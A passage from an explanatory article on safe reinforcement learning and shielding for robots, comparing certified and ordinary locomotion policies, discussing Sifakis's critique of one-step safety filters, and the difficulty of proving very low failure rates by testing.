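|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 6,288 | 6,587 | 18.95 |
| Ant | 3,016 | 3,222 | 5.43 |
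| Walker | 3,099 | 2,757 | 4.90 |
| Hopper | 1,574 | 1,348 | 22.30 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,956 | 3,025 | 0 |
| Swimmer | 158 | 68 | 27.68 |

The strict requirement reduced reward only slightly, and three of the certified strategies earned more. PPO-Lagrangian's failures here are unsurprising because it was not designed to reach zero violations. A separate test of ordinary learned strategies is more informative. Curcio and colleagues took 25 published strategies for walking and hopping robots and checked only whether they kept the robot out of unsafe states, such as a fall, and 19 failed.

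Certification requires far more computing. The humanoid strategy for the ordinary task, which has no speed limit, took nearly 17 hours on up to 1,000 processors, equivalent to about 10,900 hours on one. Other methods trained a humanoid without a certificate in 5 to 20 hours on one graphics processor.

The certificate covers only runs of a fixed length in the simulator, with starting states and disturbances from the range the engineer chose. It allows a fall in up to one scenario in a hundred, so it doesn't support the claim by Curcio and colleagues that their humanoid never falls, whatever its initial state. When they certified strategies with 1% random noise in the sensors and motors, the humanoid's guaranteed reward was about 10% lower. They have not yet tested the strategies on a physical robot.

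### Does safety last for the whole plan?

Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, argues that neither safe learning nor filtering solves the planning problem, which is to preserve an autonomous machine's safety rules at every moment while keeping its goals within reach, whatever its surroundings do. A learner trained with penalties can accept a violation in exchange for a higher reward. A limit on expected violations still allows harm in particular states, and training on more scenarios can't guarantee good behaviour in a state the learner has never met. Filters, Sifakis writes, "provide only local protection", because a series of individually acceptable actions can still end in danger.

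The warehouse robot from the section on removing unsafe actions shows how this can happen. A filter that looks one step ahead lets the robot take the ramp, because being on the ramp is not a fall, and then lets it climb, because neither the shelf nor the ledge is a fall. Once the robot is on the ledge, its only action may make it fall, so the filter has no safe action left to allow.

Results on Ascari and colleagues' smaller map provide some evidence that this weakness matters. A shield that checked one step at a time could not account for the car's failure to respond to the brakes. The shield that checked whole stretches of road had 75% fewer violations, or 98% fewer with estimates learned beforehand.

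The objection does not apply to every shield. Heck and colleagues had explained a few months earlier that shields based on the safe region guarantee safety for the whole run, although they check only one action at a time. The calculation already accounts for the future, so such a shield would block the ramp at the dock. Sifakis partly allows for this, since he exempts checks that are part of generating the plan. Carr and colleagues' shields also meet his second requirement within their models, because they keep the robot out of dead ends from which it could no longer reach its goal.

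His criticism is stronger for machines whose surroundings nobody can model completely. A safe region is only as reliable as the list of actions that other people and machines might take, and the tree of all their possible actions and reactions grows exponentially with the number of steps. His objection also applies to shields that tolerate some risk at each step, as the example of the robot with ten crossings shows.

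Sifakis has similar doubts about language models that plan by writing out their reasoning step by step. These models can be useful for arranging a trip in advance, but in their standard form they receive no feedback from a changing environment while they plan. A separate verifier could still check the finished plan, as the verifier for factory timetables did, because the check doesn't depend on how the plan was made. The verifier would again need an accurate model of the machine.

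Testing whole runs, as SMC-ES does, avoids looking only one step ahead, but it can't easily establish the failure rate of around 10⁻⁸ per hour that Sifakis considers acceptable for safety-critical systems. Showing this with 99% confidence by testing alone would take about 460 million hours without a failure. Even then, an error in the simulator could affect all of those hours without causing a test to fail.
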